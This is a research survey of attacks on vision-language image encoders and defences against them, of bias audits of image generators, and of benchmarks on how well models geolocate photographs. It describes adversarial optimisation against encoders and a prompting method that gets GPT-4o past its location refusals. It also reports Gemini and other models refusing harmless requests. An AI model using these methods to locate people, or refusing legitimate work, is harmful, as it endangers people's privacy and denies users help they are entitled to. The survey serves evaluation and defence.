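| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Ordinary CLIP, with adversarial training of the VLM | 54.8 | 0 | 36.6% | 0% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of the VLM | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

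FARE is a pretrained CLIP encoder fine-tuned on adversarial images. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size but underwent adversarial training throughout its pretraining on web-scale images and text. Malik and colleagues report that such an encoder improves on FARE by an average of 28 CIDEr points in captioning and 11.7 percentage points in question answering. The gains over ordinary CLIP are about 40 and 26 points. Under attack, a vision-language model with AdvXLCLIP-L still loses more than half its caption score and half its correct answers.

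The scores under attack are only upper limits on accuracy under the best possible attack. With a weaker attack that used a single reference answer, the VLM with ordinary CLIP still answered 12.5% of questions correctly. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in images, it got 6.2% right at 4/255 and 6.5% at 8/255. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack at 8/255 must be at least as effective as the best at 4/255. The weaker attack must therefore have missed harmful changes at 8/255.

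Malik and colleagues credit AdvXLCLIP-L's robustness to pretraining on images together with text, and argue that scale alone is not enough. One piece of evidence is that an encoder adversarially trained only on ImageNet did worse than FARE under the strongest attack. But that encoder was also smaller and had seen far less data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of text. Better evidence comes from two larger encoders that had similar pretraining and were then adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet's class labels. The better of them scored 34.4 on captions under attack, below AdvXLCLIP-L's 41.6. Size still helped somewhat when the training was similar. On COCO, the larger AdvXLCLIP-H scored 57.2 under attack, compared with 53.1 for AdvXLCLIP-L.

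Adversarial training of the whole VLM failed with ordinary CLIP. Performance fell sharply on unaltered images and was zero under the strongest attack. Malik and colleagues conclude that this training needs a robust encoder to work. The encoder stayed frozen in this experiment, so training could adjust only the projector and the language model, which received embeddings that the attack had already corrupted. CLIP can still be made robust by changing the encoder itself, as FARE does. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training added 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3 percentage points under attack, but slightly reduced performance on unaltered images. Training the robust encoder as well reduced the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, apparently because the encoder lost some of the robustness it had gained in pretraining.

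Adding a robust encoder alongside a fragile one doesn't help much. Under the weaker attack at 8/255, a VLM with a robust encoder called AdvXL-G scored 75.6 on COCO, and one with CLIP scored 8.4. A VLM with both encoders scored 10.9, because the attacker could still exploit CLIP.

The encoder also largely determined whether an attack on one VLM worked on another. Images optimised against the VLM with CLIP reduced that model's COCO score to 2.0, but the VLM with FARE still scored 114.1 on them, close to its normal 117.9, even though both used the same language model. Images optimised against the VLM with FARE transferred better, lowering the score of the VLM with CLIP from 126.5 to 44.9.

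### The cost of hardening a finished encoder

Few developers can afford to pretrain an encoder adversarially. FARE, which *Robust CLIP* introduced in 2024, offers a cheaper route. It trains the encoder to give an altered image the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the unaltered one:

loss = ‖F_original(x) − F_new(x + δ)‖²

Because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, a developer can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest. Malik and colleagues argue that this closeness also limits the new encoder's robustness.

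Wang and colleagues' dual method keeps FARE's term and adds one based on captions:

caption loss = max(s_wrong − s_right + 0.2, 0)

Here s_right is the similarity between the altered image's embedding and that of its own caption, and s_wrong is its similarity to the closest other caption in the batch. If s_right is 0.30 and s_wrong is 0.25, the loss is 0.15, and it reaches zero only when s_right exceeds s_wrong by at least 0.2. Wang and colleagues trained both methods on COCO. Without the caption term, the average scores under attack were identical to FARE's, so the difference between the two methods' scores can be attributed to the captions.

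| Encoder | Classification, unaltered | Classification, 2/255 | Captions, unaltered (CIDEr) | Captions, 2/255 (CIDEr) | Questions, unaltered | Questions, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.4% | 0.0% | 102.4 | 5.9 | 55.3% | 2.5% |
| FARE | 58.3% | 37.7% | 82.7 | 39.2 | 48.1% | 29.0% |
| Dual method | 57.4% | 38.9% | 80.8 | 41.5 | 47.5% | 30.1% |

In classification, the dual method is 1.2 points more accurate than FARE under attack and 0.9 points less accurate on unaltered images. Nearly half of the average gain under attack comes from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, where accuracy rises from 3.7% to 9.9%, which is no better than guessing. FARE does better on four of the 11 datasets. The dual method's advantage is more consistent in captioning and question answering, but the difference between the two methods is small compared with the 18 to 19 points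 of classification accuracy that both lose on unaltered images relative to ordinary CLIP.

Whether hardening a model is worthwhile depends partly on how common attacks are. If a share s of images carries an optimised change of 2/255, ordinary CLIP classifies 76.4% × (1 − s) of all images correctly. The dual method classifies 57.4% × (1 − s) + 38.9% × s correctly, so it is more accurate only when s exceeds about 33%. For question answering with AdvXLCLIP-L, Malik and colleagues' figures at 8/255 give a threshold of about 9%, because robust pretraining lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 2.7 points. A developer might accept the loss in accuracy at much lower attack rates if each successful attack does serious harm. The gap between 33% and 9% suggests that much of the loss comes from the hardening method rather than from robustness itself.

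### Defences applied when the model is used

Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, notes that adversarial fine-tuning takes a lot of computing power and may not protect against every attack. Other defences work on each image as it arrives. *ATAC* (2025) describes a counterattack, in which the operator makes a further small change to the image that moves its embedding as far as possible from where it started. If an attacker has pushed the image into a region where CLIP makes mistakes, this may push it out.

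*FPT-Noise* (2025) reports that its counterattack raised CLIP's average accuracy under attack by 52.4 points while lowering accuracy on unaltered images by only 1.1. That looks much better than adversarial fine-tuning, but the attack had a budget of just 1/255, and the attacker did not know about the defence. Results also vary between datasets. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compares eight defences of this kind. Its own method had the highest accuracy under attack on ImageNet, 60.7%, compared with 0.6% for undefended CLIP. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it reached only 28.6%, while another defence, R-TPT, reached 58.3%. *PDA* (2026) adds that researchers have mostly used CLIP-style classification to test methods that adapt the model to each image, so success there may not extend to VLMs that write free text.

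Malik and colleagues tried a simpler defence on a VLM with ordinary CLIP, adding random noise to each image before encoding it. The noise disrupts the precise pattern of pixel values that an optimised change depends on, but preserves the content of an ordinary photograph. With enough noise, the average similarity between the embeddings of attacked and original images rose from 0.53 to 0.71. Performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of VLMs with robust encoders, and performance on unaltered images hardly changed. Warning the VLM in its prompt that the image might be adversarial helped only marginally against the same attack.

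An attacker who expects noise can look for a change that works despite it, by maximising the average loss over many noisy copies:

δ* = arg max of the average over η of L(θ; x + δ + η, p, y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here η is a random draw of noise. Malik and colleagues ran this attack with a noise range that covered the defence's, and the defence still helped substantially. But they acknowledge that it does not protect against fully adaptive white-box attackers, who can fit the whole attack to the defence, and they recommend noise only against attackers with less knowledge. An operator who relies on it has to keep attackers from learning how the system works. AdvXLCLIP-L's 25.9% in question answering doesn't depend on secrecy, because the attackers in that test had full access to the model.

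## Audits of the people that image generators depict

An image generator given a prompt such as "a photo of a CEO" has to depict a gender, age and skin colour that the prompt doesn't specify. Researchers audit generators by sending them many such prompts and counting how often each group appears. These audits show what ordinary users receive, because they involve no attacker.

### How an audit works

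An auditor writes prompts that leave gender and ethnicity open, generates many images from each, labels the people in them, and compares each group's share with a baseline. People label the images in small audits, and classifiers label them in most large ones. Either way, the labels record only how a face looks, since a generated person has no identity to check them against.

Auditors need many images because each one is a random draw. For a trait that appears in about half the images, the 95% margin of error is about 98 ÷ √n percentage points, where n is the number of images. That gives 31 points for 10 images, 14 for 50, 10 for 100 and 5 for 400. The margin covers only random variation, not labelling mistakes or unrepresentative prompts.

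Two audits from 2023 became models for later ones. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports that Bianchi and colleagues generated 100 images for each of ten occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They averaged CLIP's embeddings of real portraits for each gender and race, then gave each generated face the label whose average was closest to the face's own embedding. The model depicted people in several prestigious, well-paid professions as White. Luccioni and colleagues audited 150 occupations in Stable Diffusion and other generators, and *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) summarises their result as pervasive male and White dominance.

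Audit results depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew men in 82.1% of images when the prompt named an occupation, but in 65.7% when it described the work instead. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) found that asking for a sad, angry, fearful or disgusted person produced more men than asking for just a person.

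*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such wordings. A language model writes natural-sounding prompts that don't mention gender, and classifiers that use the image generator's internal activations steer the language model towards prompts that yield mostly men or mostly women. Adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. The paper also tests a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned to reduce bias. The share of men was 49% for a standard list of prompts and 76% for prompts from the search, so balanced results on a known list are weak evidence of balance on other prompts.

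### The choice of baseline

The same images can look biased or unbiased depending on the baseline. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that women made up 10% of the engineers that Stable Diffusion drew. The table compares this figure with the paper's counts from the training data and with the US workforce share that Gupta and Brown cite.

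| Baseline | Women among engineers | Verdict on an output with 10% women |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points too few |
| US workforce, 2023 | 16% | 6 points too few |
| Training images with "engineer" in the caption | 25% | 15 points too few |
| The same, without captions that state gender | 10% | No difference |

Whether a generator appears to overrepresent or underrepresent a group can depend on the baseline. In Gupta and Brown's audit, 60% of the nurses drawn by Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) were women. That is 10 percentage points above an equal share but 27 points below the 87% in the US nursing workforce.

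The two training-data baselines differ because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training set, 68% of captions for female mechanics stated the gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A prompt that says only "mechanic" therefore resembles the captions that accompany mostly men. Seshadri and colleagues measured how far the model exaggerates its data as

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

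where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. For engineers, the first training baseline gives 40 − 25 = 15 points. Across 62 occupations the average was 12.6 points. It fell to 8.7 when the team left out captions that state gender, and to 4.4 when they also chose the captions most similar to their prompts. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it was 0.7.

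The model therefore reproduces its training data quite closely, and most of the apparent exaggeration comes from differences between training captions and users' prompts. A user who asks for an engineer and gets a man nine times out of ten sees the same skew whatever its cause, but knowing the cause helps in finding a remedy, such as rewriting training captions to resemble what users type.

The same mismatch weakens another comparison. AlDahoul and colleagues generated 10,000 images of "a person" with SDXL. Men made up 65% of the images but half of a sample of faces from LAION-5B, and White people made up 47% of the images but 63% of the sample. They conclude that the training data can't fully explain the model's biases. But they had selected the sample by searching captions for words such as "woman" and "man", and their prompt contained neither.

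A workforce baseline also depends on the country. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) compared five generators with German employment statistics and found no gender bias beyond the imbalance in the workforce, unlike an earlier study that used US figures. In technical and engineering work, four of the five generators drew a smaller share of men than the statistics show. However, the two studies tested different models, and *BAFIS* could only roughly match its 151 occupations to the official categories.

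When prompts name no occupation, an audit can compare the generated faces with the world's population. Wei and colleagues did this for 56,000 faces from four Western and four Chinese generators. In six of the eight, more than 80% of the faces looked 20 to 39 years old. Young Black women made up 1.3% of faces on average, a quarter of the share an unbiased generator would produce. Separate counts of age, gender and race would not have revealed the size of that gap. The Western and Chinese models had broadly similar biases, and prompting the Chinese models in Chinese did not remove theirs.

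### Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5

Many audits cover open models, which are free to run in bulk. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tested two commercial models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available in late January 2026. The audit generated 400 images per model for each of four prompts that a user might think interchangeable, 3,200 images in all. Each prompt was followed by the word "photorealistic". DeepFace, a widely used program, labelled gender, race and age.

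| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

The two models had opposite gender defaults, so the combined figure of 61.5% women describes neither. Both were leading commercial systems at the time, which makes it unlikely that gender bias simply follows from a model's quality. GPT depicted almost all men for "a human being" but mostly women for "someone", so an audit with a single prompt could have been misleading.

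DeepFace classified nearly everyone in both models' images as White (95.9% for Gemini and 96.9% for GPT). It classified nobody in Gemini's 1,600 images as Black or Asian.

Balestrio measured skin tone separately, after correcting for lighting and masking out eyes, eyebrows and lips. Nearly 90% of GPT's faces fell into the two lightest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. Gemini's faces were darker on average and more varied, although DeepFace had classified almost all of them as White. Balestrio suggests that make-up explains part of the difference, because the models often drew women with blush or warm-toned cosmetics.

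### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown compared Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL and 3 Medium on 20 occupations, ten historically dominated by men and ten by women. They used five prompt phrasings per occupation and generated 20 images per phrasing, for 2,000 images per model and 8,000 in total. They used DeepFace to label gender.

Men appeared in 76.4% of all images and in 57.6% of those for the ten female-coded occupations. The paper reports that the models under-represent women by 20 to 46 points on average relative to the US workforce. This range combines averages of 20 to 31 points over all occupations with averages of 26 to 46 points over the female-coded ones.

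| Model | Men, all occupations | Shortfall of women against workforce, all occupations | Same, female-coded occupations | Average distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 41.1 points | 28.9 points |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 39.8 points | 31.5 points |
| XL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 45.9 points | 32.5 points |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 26.0 points | 29.1 points |

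Again, whether newer models are fairer depends on the baseline. The newest of the four is clearly the best when compared with the workforce, but no better than the oldest when compared with equal shares. The second result is partly due to its images of pilots, 98% of which show men, up from 80–88% in earlier models. Bias rose up to SDXL and then fell.

Other biases can grow while this one shrinks. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 13,200 faces with each of two models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. The newer model's faces looked younger and varied less in age. When the prompt had no adjective, its faces of women had embeddings closer to those of its "attractive" faces than to those of its "unattractive" ones. This was not true of its faces of men.

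### Errors by the DeepFace classifier

DeepFace, trained mainly on real photographs, misidentifies the gender of women far more often than that of men in generated images. Doh and colleagues tested it on faces whose prompts specified only gender and race. It correctly labelled 99.6% of the men generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but only 51.1% of the women. For version 3.5, the figures were 100% and 76.5%. It did worst on women whom the prompt called "unhappy", recognising only about one in ten as women.

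These tests treat the prompt as the correct label, so if a generator drew a man when asked for a woman, a classifier that labelled him correctly would be marked wrong. But FairFace, another classifier, recognised 96.8% and 99.8% of the same women, so the generators had mostly followed the prompt and the mistakes came from DeepFace.

Such errors could greatly change an audit. If the classifier labels all men correctly, then

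true share of women = share labelled as women ÷ share of women labelled correctly

DeepFace labelled 42.4% of the people in the female-coded occupations as women. If it recognises 76.5% of women, the true share is 55%, so women are the majority. If it recognises only 51.1%, the true share is 83%, slightly above the 81% average in Gupta and Brown's workforce figures, so the images do not underrepresent women relative to the workforce.

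Gupta and Brown checked the labels. One of them looked at 50 random images and agreed with DeepFace on 48. The worse error rate would produce about 11 errors in 50 labels, so it almost certainly doesn't apply to the whole set. The better rate would produce three or four, which is compatible with the two they found. The earlier *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) also called the discrepancies between DeepFace and human labels minor, although it found that DeepFace underestimates ages, especially men's.

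But even two errors in 50 could matter. About half of the sample should have come from female-coded occupations. If both errors were women in that half whom DeepFace labelled as men, the error rate there would be 8%, and correcting for it would reduce the male share from 57.6% to just under 50%.

Audits of SDXL that did not use DeepFace give further reason to doubt its gender labels. AlDahoul and colleagues trained a classifier that labelled gender almost perfectly on 20,000 SDXL test images. It classified 99.3% of SDXL's nurses as women. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025) labelled 50 nurses by hand and found that all were women. DeepFace's figure was 60%. The studies used different prompts, but a classifier that mislabels many women as men would explain the gap.

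The claim that Stable Diffusion draws mostly men even in female-coded jobs is therefore uncertain. The evidence that it draws mostly men in male-coded jobs is much stronger, because the other methods give similar results. DeepFace classified 97% of SDXL's programmers as men, and AlDahoul and colleagues' classifier put the figure at 99.4%. Hammad and Sowah labelled images by hand and found that 4% of SDXL's scientists were women, compared with 48% in the US workforce.

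When DeepFace mistakes women for men, it lowers the measured share of women, so this error can't explain Gemini's 93.7%. GPT's measured share is 29.4%, but the true share could be 38% if DeepFace misses women in GPT's images at the same rate as in Stable Diffusion 3.5's. Nobody has measured that rate for GPT's images.

### Instructions to diversify people

The easiest remedy is to ask for variety in the prompt. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five generators and five occupations, with ten images from a plain prompt and ten from one with added instructions. The main instruction was "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch". At least two people labelled each image.

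The instructions changed the images a great deal, often too much. Every CEO from Google's Imagen 4.0 was White with the plain prompt, but with the instructions 89% were Asian and 11% were Black, and the share of women rose from 50% to 90%. CEOs from Grok-2 Image went from all men to all women. SDXL Turbo's images went from ten White teachers to ten Asian ones, although the paper lists a fixed random seed for that model, so its images may not be independent. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 came closest to racial balance among CEOs, at 40% Asian, 20% Black and 40% White.

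Ten images are enough to detect a complete reversal like Imagen's, which chance would almost never produce, but too few to establish the new share. The percentages leave out people with rarer labels, so 89% and 11% must mean eight and one of nine images. A generator that draws White CEOs 28% of the time would produce none in nine images about once in 20 attempts, and one that draws them 74% of the time would produce ten out of ten about as often. The data therefore support a change from a large majority to a minority, but not from all to none.

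Smaller changes are even weaker evidence, because a generator equally likely to depict a woman or a man would produce two to eight women in ten images about 98% of the time. The share of women among DALL·E 3's teachers fell from 70% to 60%, a difference of one image.

The instruction's design may explain some of the extreme results. Raza and colleagues asked for diversity across the batch, but their sample code for DALL·E 3 requests one image at a time. A model that receives each request separately can't coordinate variation across the batch. If it avoids the stereotype in the same way each time, the pictures will be uniform in a new way.

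A more reliable method is to choose the person's attributes at random outside the model. AlDahoul and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL into 12 versions, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and had software pick a version at random for each image. When each version was equally likely to be picked, women made up between 48% and 53% of the images in all 32 professions. The races were less evenly represented. Among doctors, for instance, their classifier labelled 28% as Middle Eastern and 6% as Latino.

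Companies can also add instructions that the user didn't write. Hammad and Sowah found that OpenAI's interface rewrote every prompt before DALL·E 3 received it. "A Doctor" became a paragraph about a South Asian woman in a white coat. When they asked for no changes, the software still rewrote the prompt, to describe a Middle Eastern man. In the generated images, women outnumbered men in 28 of the 30 professions. Women made up 78% of the CEOs and 73% of the pilots, although only about 6% of real pilots are women.

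Klassert and colleagues used a longer list of occupations and found an equal gender split for the same model. Both results differ sharply from those for other generators of the period, and the rewriting is a likely reason. If so, a rule OpenAI added determined much of who appeared in the images, rather than anything DALL·E 3 had learned.

### Gemini in February 2024

The prompt "a pilot" doesn't specify gender, so an image of a woman is consistent with it, though researchers often call DALL·E 3's surplus of women over-correction. In the best-known case of over-correction, Google's Gemini chatbot diversified the people in its images even when the history specified in the prompt determined who should appear.

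In February 2024, users who asked Gemini for German soldiers of 1943 received pictures of Black and Asian people in uniform. Others posted images of Vikings, popes and founders of the United States that showed them as people of colour. Some also reported that Gemini refused to draw White people. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after a severe backlash, as Hammad and Sowah recount.

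A day later, Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that two things had gone wrong. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for someone walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. That tuning failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Google co-founder Sergey Brin admitted that the company had "messed up".

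Google restored the ability to generate images of people in August 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3. Google offered the feature first to paying users and only for prompts in English, and it continued to block photorealistic images of identifiable individuals.

Balestrio's audit gives some idea of the defaults two years after the episode. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew almost only White people for neutral prompts, so Google was evidently not varying race by default, at least in the version it sells to programmers. The chatbot may add its own instructions. Imagen 4.0's images of CEOs suggest that the opposite extreme was still possible when a prompt asked for diversity.

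### What a fair default would be

Hammad and Sowah ask whether generators should match real-world statistics or show men and women equally, and who should decide. People who favour real-world shares can argue that pictures of pilots inform viewers about the profession, so showing 73% of pilots as women misinforms them. But real-world shares vary by country and change over time, and a generator that copied them would keep showing children the present division of jobs. Equal shares favour neither gender, but they are harder to apply to race, because each group's share depends on how many categories the developer recognises.

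One argument for equal shares is that images influence beliefs. AlDahoul and colleagues showed US participants six generated images and then asked for an estimate, such as the percentage of US accountants who are men. A separate group answered without seeing any images. Compared with that group, participants who saw varied images gave less stereotyped estimates on all four questions, and those who saw uniform images from SDXL gave more stereotyped estimates on three. Telling participants that AI had made the images made no significant difference.

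The experiment is good evidence of an immediate effect, but participants answered right after seeing the images, so it did not test whether the effect lasts. Less stereotyped estimates are also not always more accurate, so someone who values accuracy could cite the same experiment as a warning.

AlDahoul and colleagues propose letting users set the shares themselves, which avoids imposing one answer on everybody. The developer still has to choose a default for users who specify nothing, and every audit of neutral prompts tests that default. Public opinion may not settle the choice either. When Klassert and colleagues asked people to vote on which of two generators' images looked less biased, the votes agreed only partly with the statistical measures.

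The Gemini episode made the disagreement seem broader than it is. Supporters of equal shares and supporters of real-world shares can agree that a picture of a German soldier in 1943 should be historically accurate. They differ over prompts such as "a CEO", where any single picture is acceptable and only the pattern over many pictures can be unfair. A more capable model may better distinguish these two kinds of prompt, but it can't determine which pattern is fair, so the developer still has to choose.

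## Tests of what models infer about people and places in photographs

A VLM can expose private facts about someone without having stored anything about them. If a user uploads a stranger's photograph and asks where the person lives, a more accurate model is more likely to cause harm, because a wrong answer usually protects the person. *Multi-PA* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes private facts that a model reads directly from an image, such as a credit card number, from those it infers from visual clues and those it recalls from its training data. Extraction attacks concern only recall. Removing duplicates from the training data doesn't stop a model from reading or inferring private facts, because the evidence is in the image the user supplies.

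### Street views and selfies in an early test

For *MMDT*, a broad trustworthiness benchmark, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,816 recent street views and asked VLMs to locate them. OpenAI's GPT-4o named the correct country for 98.16% of them, the city for 60.23% and the ZIP code for 27.13%. The models rarely refused. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these figures are mainly useful as a historical baseline.

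The same benchmark asked models to infer personal attributes, such as age and ethnicity, from 435 selfies and identity photographs. GPT-4V, GPT-4o's predecessor, was among the most successful. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.2 refused, and Xu and colleagues attribute the refusals to strict rules about images of people. GPT-4o would name a street's ZIP code but would not guess the age of a person in a selfie. This difference reflects OpenAI's refusal training rather than the model's ability.

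Accuracy also measures harm less clearly for personal attributes than for places, because a wrong guess about someone's ethnicity can harm them too.

### Newer models compared with people

Four later studies compared models with people. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) asked 13 models "Where is it?" about 500 photographs from California, including staged selfies near private homes. It gave the same task to 268 online workers with little or no experience of locating photographs. *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) let models turn and move through Google Street View from 1,200 starting points in 100 cities, and six volunteers used the same interface.

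The other two used expert players of GeoGuessr, an online game about locating Street View scenes. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested models on 6,000 Flickr photographs, without metadata or search tools, and compared the results with published figures for top players. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 42 rounds from the finals of the game's world championship.

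| Study | Model and its error | People and their error |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, median 4.6 km | Inexperienced workers, median 37 km |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, median 5 km | Volunteers, median 996 km |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, median 37 km | Champion players, median 151 km, on other images |
| Mao and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, 207 km (converted from its average score) | Better of two finalists, 70 km (converted likewise) |

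The models clearly beat ordinary people. Gemini 3 Flash named the right city in 50.1% of rounds, compared with 7.1% for the volunteers. The 5 km in the second row needs context, because Mukherjee and colleagues chose every starting point within two miles of a city's listed coordinates. A model that recognised the city and gave those coordinates would be at most about 3 km off.

It is less certain whether models beat experts. Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability with outdoor photographs, but the human players saw different images from the models and could move around the scene. Mao and colleagues tested both on the same places, and the experts won by 4,770 points to 4,352, out of a possible 5,000. That comparison was also uneven, because the players had one minute and a map to click on, while the models had up to 40 steps but had to state coordinates.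 The human score also takes the better of two guesses in each round. When the model was not allowed to move, its score rose to 4,646, perhaps because it wasted fewer steps. With only 42 rounds, chance could explain part of that rise.

GeoGuessr points also say little about privacy. Researchers estimate the scoring rule as

score = 5000 × e^(−d ÷ 1,492)

where d is the error in kilometres. A guess 25 km away earns about 4,917 points and a guess 1 km away about 4,997. To a stalker, that is the difference between knowing the city and knowing the neighbourhood.

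Three studies report how often models place a photograph within 1 km of where it was taken, and their results are similar. Claude Mythos Preview placed 23.7% of Anthropic's photographs within that distance. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used 525 ordinary outdoor photographs with no metadata or famous landmarks, and Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of them within 1 km. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026), a study for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, tested models on 52 photographs that had never appeared online. Several models placed at least ten of them (19%) within 1 km. The best placed more than half within 25 km, but none came close to finding the exact spot every time.

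### How a model narrows down a location

Shi and colleagues designed a two-stage attack that locates photographs and needs only prompts. The model first lists clues in the photograph, such as signs, road markings, plants and building styles, without guessing the location. It then uses web searches to narrow the location from country to region, city, neighbourhood and street, checking each guess against the clues. With GPT-5-mini, the attack placed 17.0% of photographs within 1 km of their true location, compared with 7.6% when the researchers just asked for the location.

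The model's explanations suggest that different clues matter for rough and precise location guesses. Plants and climate each appeared in about three-quarters of the explanations for photographs that the model placed only roughly, while signs appeared in 69% of those for photographs it placed within 1 km. Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 9 km, but a few guesses were so far off that its mean error was 521 km.

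The attack cost less than 20 cents per photograph. People could do this before, but it took skill and patience. In 2019, newspapers reported that a stalker had found the home of the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka from a reflection in her eyes in a selfie. Luo and colleagues staged similar photographs with reflections in cars and glass, and found that these were still the hardest for models. For most other photographs, the main change is that someone without the skill can now try hundreds cheaply.

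### Linking facts to one person

*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in November 2025, tests whether models can connect scattered facts about the same person. It uses 40 invented people, each with ten images and a written description, with details such as faces, fingerprints, addresses and travel records. Four tasks test whether a model can find and read private details. Another five test whether it can link them, for example by deciding whether two images show the same person or by working from a face to a place and then to an identity.

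The researchers tested more than 50 models and counted refusals as failures. The table gives scores on the linking tasks for four of them.

| Model | Score, all questions | Score, answered questions only | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.87 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.92 | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 45% |

When GPT-5 answered, it linked facts about as well as the other three models, although it seems the safest of the four judging by the first column alone. Elsewhere, the paper gives GPT-5's refusal rate as about 50%, which fits the scores better, since 0.46 ÷ 0.50 is 0.92.

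Sun and colleagues found that a model's parameter count did not predict how much it revealed. Qwen3-VL scored 0.871 with 4 billion parameters and 0.874 with 32 billion, while the older QvQ, with 72 billion, scored 0.632. This is good evidence that a small model can be dangerous, but weaker evidence that size makes no difference, because the tasks may have been too easy to separate the better models. Many of them scored exactly 0.963 on matching English text to images, which corresponds to 26 right answers out of 27.

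The paper also concludes that stronger reasoning raises the risk unless alignment (here, training to refuse such requests) offsets it. Versions of Qwen3-VL that reason before answering scored three to four points higher on a 100-point scale than versions that don't. Asking Llama 4 to identify the relevant facts and connect them step by step raised its score from 0.85 to 0.91. These effects are much smaller than the 41-point gap between Qwen3-VL and GPT-5, which comes almost entirely from refusals.

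GPT-5 refused 30% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 68% at the highest, while its score fell from 0.50 to 0.10. Refusals explain only part of this drop. If GPT-5 had answered the other 32% of questions as accurately as before, it would have scored more than 0.20, so some of those answers must have been wrong or incomplete. The result is only partly evidence that longer reasoning makes a model more careful about privacy.

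### Refusals and legitimate requests

A model that refuses every request to locate an image or describe what it shows fails people with legitimate reasons to ask. A journalist may need to check where a video of an airstrike comes from. Mukherjee and colleagues mention disaster response, where rescuers may have photographs without coordinates. A blind person might ask an assistant to read a street sign or describe who is nearby. But a stalker may ask the same question as the journalist, and the model can't reliably tell who is asking or why.

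Zhang and colleagues proposed a score that gives credit for refusing sensitive questions only if the model still answers harmless ones. Luo and colleagues tried to strike this balance by adding privacy instructions to the prompt, but the models refused too many harmless requests and still answered too many risky ones. Llama Guard 4, a separate safety filter from Meta, consistently labelled the requests to infer locations as safe.

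Refusals can also be easy to get around. In tests by Luo and colleagues, GPT-4o gave a usable address for only 13% of the photographs. When they asked it to examine the visual clues before answering, it gave one for 74% of the photographs it had left unanswered. In about 12% of those cases, the location was accurate to within 564 metres, the radius that California law treats as "precise geolocation". Claude Opus 4 answered 94% of the photographs it had left unanswered, though only 4% were within that radius.

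A developer could instead let the model name a country or city but not a street. That would satisfy someone curious about a holiday picture while withholding the most dangerous detail, but it would not help a journalist who needs the exact building. It also would not fully stop an attacker, who could ask one model to list the clues and give the list to another. Luo and colleagues showed that passing clues between models this way improves guesses about location.

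Journalists have to show others how they know where a photograph was taken, whereas a stalker can go to the address and look. *GeoRC* (2026), a benchmark built with champion GeoGuessr players, suggests that models may be close to experts in accuracy but are much worse at giving explanations that people can check. A model that is right a quarter of the time may therefore be more useful to a stalker than to a journalist who wants to publish a location, although it can still give the journalist places to check.

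### What people can do before posting a photograph

Many cameras store coordinates in the image file. Deleting this metadata prevents anyone from reading the location there, but models can still try to infer it from the picture itself. Captions can also help reveal the location. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), which used a Korean benchmark, found that all the models struggled with images alone, but the best placed more than 45% of images within 1 km of the correct location when the caption contained explicit clues.

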